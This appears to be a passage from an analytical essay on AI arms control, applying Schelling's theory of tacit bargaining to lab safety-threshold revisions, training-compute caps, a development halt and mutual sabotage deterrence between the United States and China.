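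Each change also had a reason other than convenience. Anthropic explained in July that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a constant rate of progress would not show. Other changes added restrictions, such as the research threshold itself in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025. A revision in May 2026 both tightened and loosened the threshold for new biological weapons. It lowered the harm required from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, but raised the capability required of a model from giving significant help to standing in for scarce world-leading specialists.

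The revisions look like the disputes over what counted as enriched uranium or a heavy cruiser, in which the definition changed and the headline limit stayed roughly the same. They are hard to read as salami tactics because they don't move up a single scale the way Iran's enrichment levels did. The record does not show whether a given change was honest, because a sincere correction and a convenient one can have the same wording. Schelling's argument suggests that this matters because, when a line has no obvious rationale, outsiders cannot tell whether its owner moved it for a good reason, and they may expect it to move again.

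OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also changed which abilities they track. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. If the companies were bargaining at all, it was over categories as well as degrees.

Anthropic's largest change was to what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's stated reasons included ambiguous thresholds, safeguards that no company could put in place alone, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

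An Anthropic employee wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic weakened the commitment partly because its competitors had not matched it, and a sharper threshold would not have changed that.

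The same policy contains something closer to an offer in a tacit bargain. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own development until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". A clause in OpenAI's framework since April 2025 works in the other direction. Under it, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

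## What the argument implies for AI limits between states

If rivals can tacitly agree only on limits that mark a difference in kind, as Schelling argued, and AI systems improve by degrees, then no tacit limit on AI capability should last. Each government could build a system slightly better than its last one and call it more of the same.

How far this conclusion extends depends on how the argument is read. On the strict reading, a signed cap on training compute would fail for the same reason as an unspoken one, but numerical limits in arms treaties have lasted a long time, which is strong evidence against that. On the tacit-only reading, a signed cap could hold, but limits that states reach without negotiating would run into trouble. Such unnegotiated limits may be the only kind available for now. In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement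 between the United States and China, although the two governments have since agreed to a dialogue.

On the conspicuousness reading, even a tacit limit could hold if one point on the scale stood out to both sides. Scales of AI ability have few such points, partly because the United States and China don't share a scale. Tests of AI models in both countries are at an early stage and largely unstandardised (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so a score that American developers all recognise may mean little in China.

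The inference would also fail if AI progress contained a break that both sides recognised. The most likely candidate is the point at which AI systems take over AI research from people. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes AI development as continuous, with no single threshold that would make one country all-powerful. States could also limit something easier to count than ability, such as chips. A limit may still be worth having even if it lasts only a year or two.

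Each proposal therefore needs to be assessed separately, by asking whether both states would pick out the same line without prompting, see the same measurement and recognise a small breach, and where either could plausibly stop after crossing the line.

### A negotiated cap on training compute

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres to enforce these limits.

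Other people who want a cap have chosen very different numbers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses 10^27 operations in its example, a thousand times as many. The European and Californian laws use 10^25 and 10^26. All four numbers are powers of ten, so convention narrows the choice, but none stands out. This is weak evidence about what two governments would choose, since nobody who picked these numbers was trying to match anyone else. A treaty would settle the choice by specifying one number, at least until the parties had to choose a new one.

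The number would still have no obvious rationale. The draft treaty concedes that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so it sets the cap low. Developers have already exceeded it with DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. A government that wanted to exceed the cap could point out that models trained with four or five times as much compute as the cap allows had caused no catastrophe. In laboratory experiments, groups that were unsure where a danger point lay usually failed to stay clear of it.

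There is also an obvious next stopping place, at 10^25. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects an agreement to raise its cap in steps as the risks become more manageable, and asks what should trigger each step. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending it once it has served its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. A path to higher limits may make a low limit easier to accept, but on Schelling's account it would also make states less afraid to break the low limit.

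### A disputed training run

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a cap of 10^24 operations, and a Chinese company trains a model on 1,000 chips for 28 days. Both governments know the number of chips and the dates. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so each government also has to estimate the average rate they achieved.

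| | Assumed share of top speed | Estimated size of the run |
|---|---|---|
| China | 40% | 0.97 × 10^24 |
| United States | 42% | 1.02 × 10^24 |

Neither government is lying, and the two models they imagine would be practically identical. But if the United States retaliates, China will believe it is being punished for a lawful run. If the United States announces that it will overlook runs up to 10 per cent above the cap, Chinese developers can plan for 1.1 × 10^24, and the next dispute will be about a run of 1.12 × 10^24.

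Now suppose the company is in a third country, and the United States and China must each decide whether to impose sanctions that work only if both join in. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 10 per cent in either direction, the American estimate implies a chance of just under 60 per cent that China's is also above the cap. With the payoffs from the two-witness model, the United States would need a two-thirds chance to impose sanctions, so it holds back. It would also hold back if its estimate were 1.03 × 10^24. Once China expects this, it has less reason to impose sanctions when its own estimate is just above the cap, and the cap starts to fail.

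The draft treaty's lower threshold partly solves this problem. If nobody had approved the run, its exact size would hardly matter, because both estimates are about a hundred times the level at which a developer needs approval. A dispute like this one could arise only over an approved run, which inspectors would already be monitoring. They could measure how heavily the chips were being used, so the two governments would no longer have to guess.

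### A halt to training more advanced systems

A complete halt looks more like "no gas". It is simple enough that both governments might think of it without prompting, and the public has already seen a similar proposal. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and more than 30,000 people signed.

However, there are two obvious ways to halt. Each country could stop where it is, or both could stop at the level of the best existing system. The first rule would preserve the American lead, which Finke puts at around seven months and Asia Society at two or three. The second would let Chinese developers catch up. The two governments would therefore have reasons to prefer different rules, like the parachutists who landed at different distances from the bridge.

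A halt would be easy to check if every AI chip were switched off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, mentions this as a last resort, since it would also end the economic benefits of existing models. Most proposals would let people keep using those models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Barnett says the distinction is sharp today but may blur. A large enough group of finished models might do AI research without any new training run. Developers also update models after release, so a company could improve a permitted model through many small updates, much as Schelling's child went from wading to swimming.

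A large new training run would be harder to excuse because it would look deliberate. Both sides would also struggle to identify a stopping point between one forbidden run and a renewed race. In this respect, a halt should have more authority than a cap.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a halt could be in each state's own interest. In its model, a state either pauses completely or races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If states fear losing control of AI enough, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Under some conditions each will still race if it expects the other to, so the difficulty is trust. Because the model gives states only two options, whereas an earlier one let them choose any level of precaution, it can't show that a halt is more stable than a partial limit. It does suggest that a line both sides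 expect each other to keep would help.

Even a sharp line can become harder to keep over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to respond and must monitor more closely to deter cheating.

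In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause of five years. Gan's figures rest on assumed values that governments place on winning and on safety, so they are only illustrations. The mechanism is more informative than the figures. The halt remains a difference in kind, while the temptation to break it grows by degrees. In the model, this temptation would stop growing if the two countries also stopped adding computing power.

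### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a different kind of restraint, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Responses could range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Of the three proposals, this is the closest to tacit bargaining, because a basic version needs no treaty.

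One suggested red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. AI may take over this work one task at a time, which would make the change one of degree even though the red line sounds like a difference in kind. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI progress will accelerate smoothly, which invites salami tactics, and that a state that waited for full automation might respond too late. In 2026 even people with unusual access to Anthropic's data could not agree on whether the company had crossed a similar threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less than they did.

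AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines for automated research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivates it. A limit on the number of AI agents doing research, for example, would be easier to check but might miss a small group of very capable agents.

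The two governments would also rely on separate, secret estimates. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek-R1 surprised many American officials in January 2025 for roughly that reason.

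Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a convincing threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival states could no longer observe or interfere with them.

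Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts the unclear red lines for AI with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid. Courts also enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct. Governments could clarify their red lines through talks or, if those failed, through early acts of sabotage.

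The power grid example works best for large breaches. A nationwide blackout would be an unmistakable breach wherever the limit was set, but a project that automates a little more of its research each month may never produce such a clear event. The legal comparison also leaves out the judge, who can decide what was reasonable when two parties disagree.

Sabotage is also a matter of degree, with no obvious place to stop. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) looks to the Cold War for lessons about new technologies and the rivalry between the United States and China. He recalls that in 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons in a war over Berlin. Schelling thought the point of using a few would be to show resolve and raise the perceived risk of a wider war, not to destroy targets. The defence official Paul Nitze responded with a version of Schelling's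 own question, "Why not eleven?" He objected that the Soviet Union might answer three weapons with six, the United States would use 12, and eventually somebody would launch a full attack.

Gavin sees a tension between Schelling's advice on stabilizing the nuclear balance and his advice on exploiting the risk of war. Sabotage deterrence has the same tension, because its supporters want rivals to be open with each other while leaving some threats ambiguous.

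The limited evidence from war games is less alarming than Nitze's objection. In the exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which led to a stable contest in which both continued more slowly. This resembles the "degree war" whose possibility Schelling considered in 1966. The exercises were few and the players risked nothing, but the results suggest that sabotage need not escalate indefinitely and that it may not stop anyone from developing more advanced AI.

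### Ways to strengthen a limit, and their weaknesses

A cap of 10^24 operations could become conspicuous once published, as 1,550 warheads did. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by a factor of between three and 60 a year according to estimates that Barnett collected. At the slowest of those rates, it would take a little over four years before a run of 10^22 operations could achieve what one of 10^24 achieves today. At the fastest, it would take just over a year.

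Governments could lower the cap, but at the slowest rate it would fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, and each reduction would reopen the bargaining. The warhead limits were easier to keep fixed because a warhead's destructive power did not triple every year.

A ban on research into better algorithms could slow this erosion. The draft treaty includes one. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant work, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a ban needs a definition of forbidden research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could check compliance, deliberately leaves that definition open. Negotiators would then be arguing about categories of research instead of numbers. Interviews would also reveal much less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

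Shared inspection could give states a common signal. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip to report how people have used it. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Both governments would then have the same measurement of the disputed training run and would not have to guess.

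A limit on compute would still be based on a measurement of compute, not of danger, and somebody would have to check the hardware. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance would be only about 10 per cent with 100 compromised devices, so the smallest breaches would be the hardest to find. Past treaties also show that good inspection can't keep a government in an agreement it wants to leave.

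A few coarse levels can hold better than a fine scale because small errors seldom move a case from one level to another. The two thresholds in the draft treaty are a hundredfold apart, so governments would rarely confuse a training run near one with a training run near the other. But developers have a strong incentive to build up to a boundary, as navies did with their 10,000-ton cruisers, and a small error there can put a run on the wrong side.

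A limit can also apply to a visible act instead of a level of ability. The draft treaty bans anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen is a point on a scale, but a secret data centre with thousands of chips would exceed it so clearly that nobody would argue over the count. Some acts are harder to observe. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) recounts that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But an outsider can't easily tell how much an AI system shaped such a decision. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an American promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Rivals might doubt it, because AI could make the United States so strong that it could break the promise with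 few consequences, and later leaders might have different intentions.

Doubt about where the danger begins is harder to remove, because neither inspection nor a clearer text would resolve it. Barnett recommends caution because governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it. If they set a cap far below any plausible danger, they could tolerate a training run 2 per cent over it, as parties to arms treaties tolerated small excesses. But a lower cap would also make them give up more useful AI, which would increase the temptation to exceed it.
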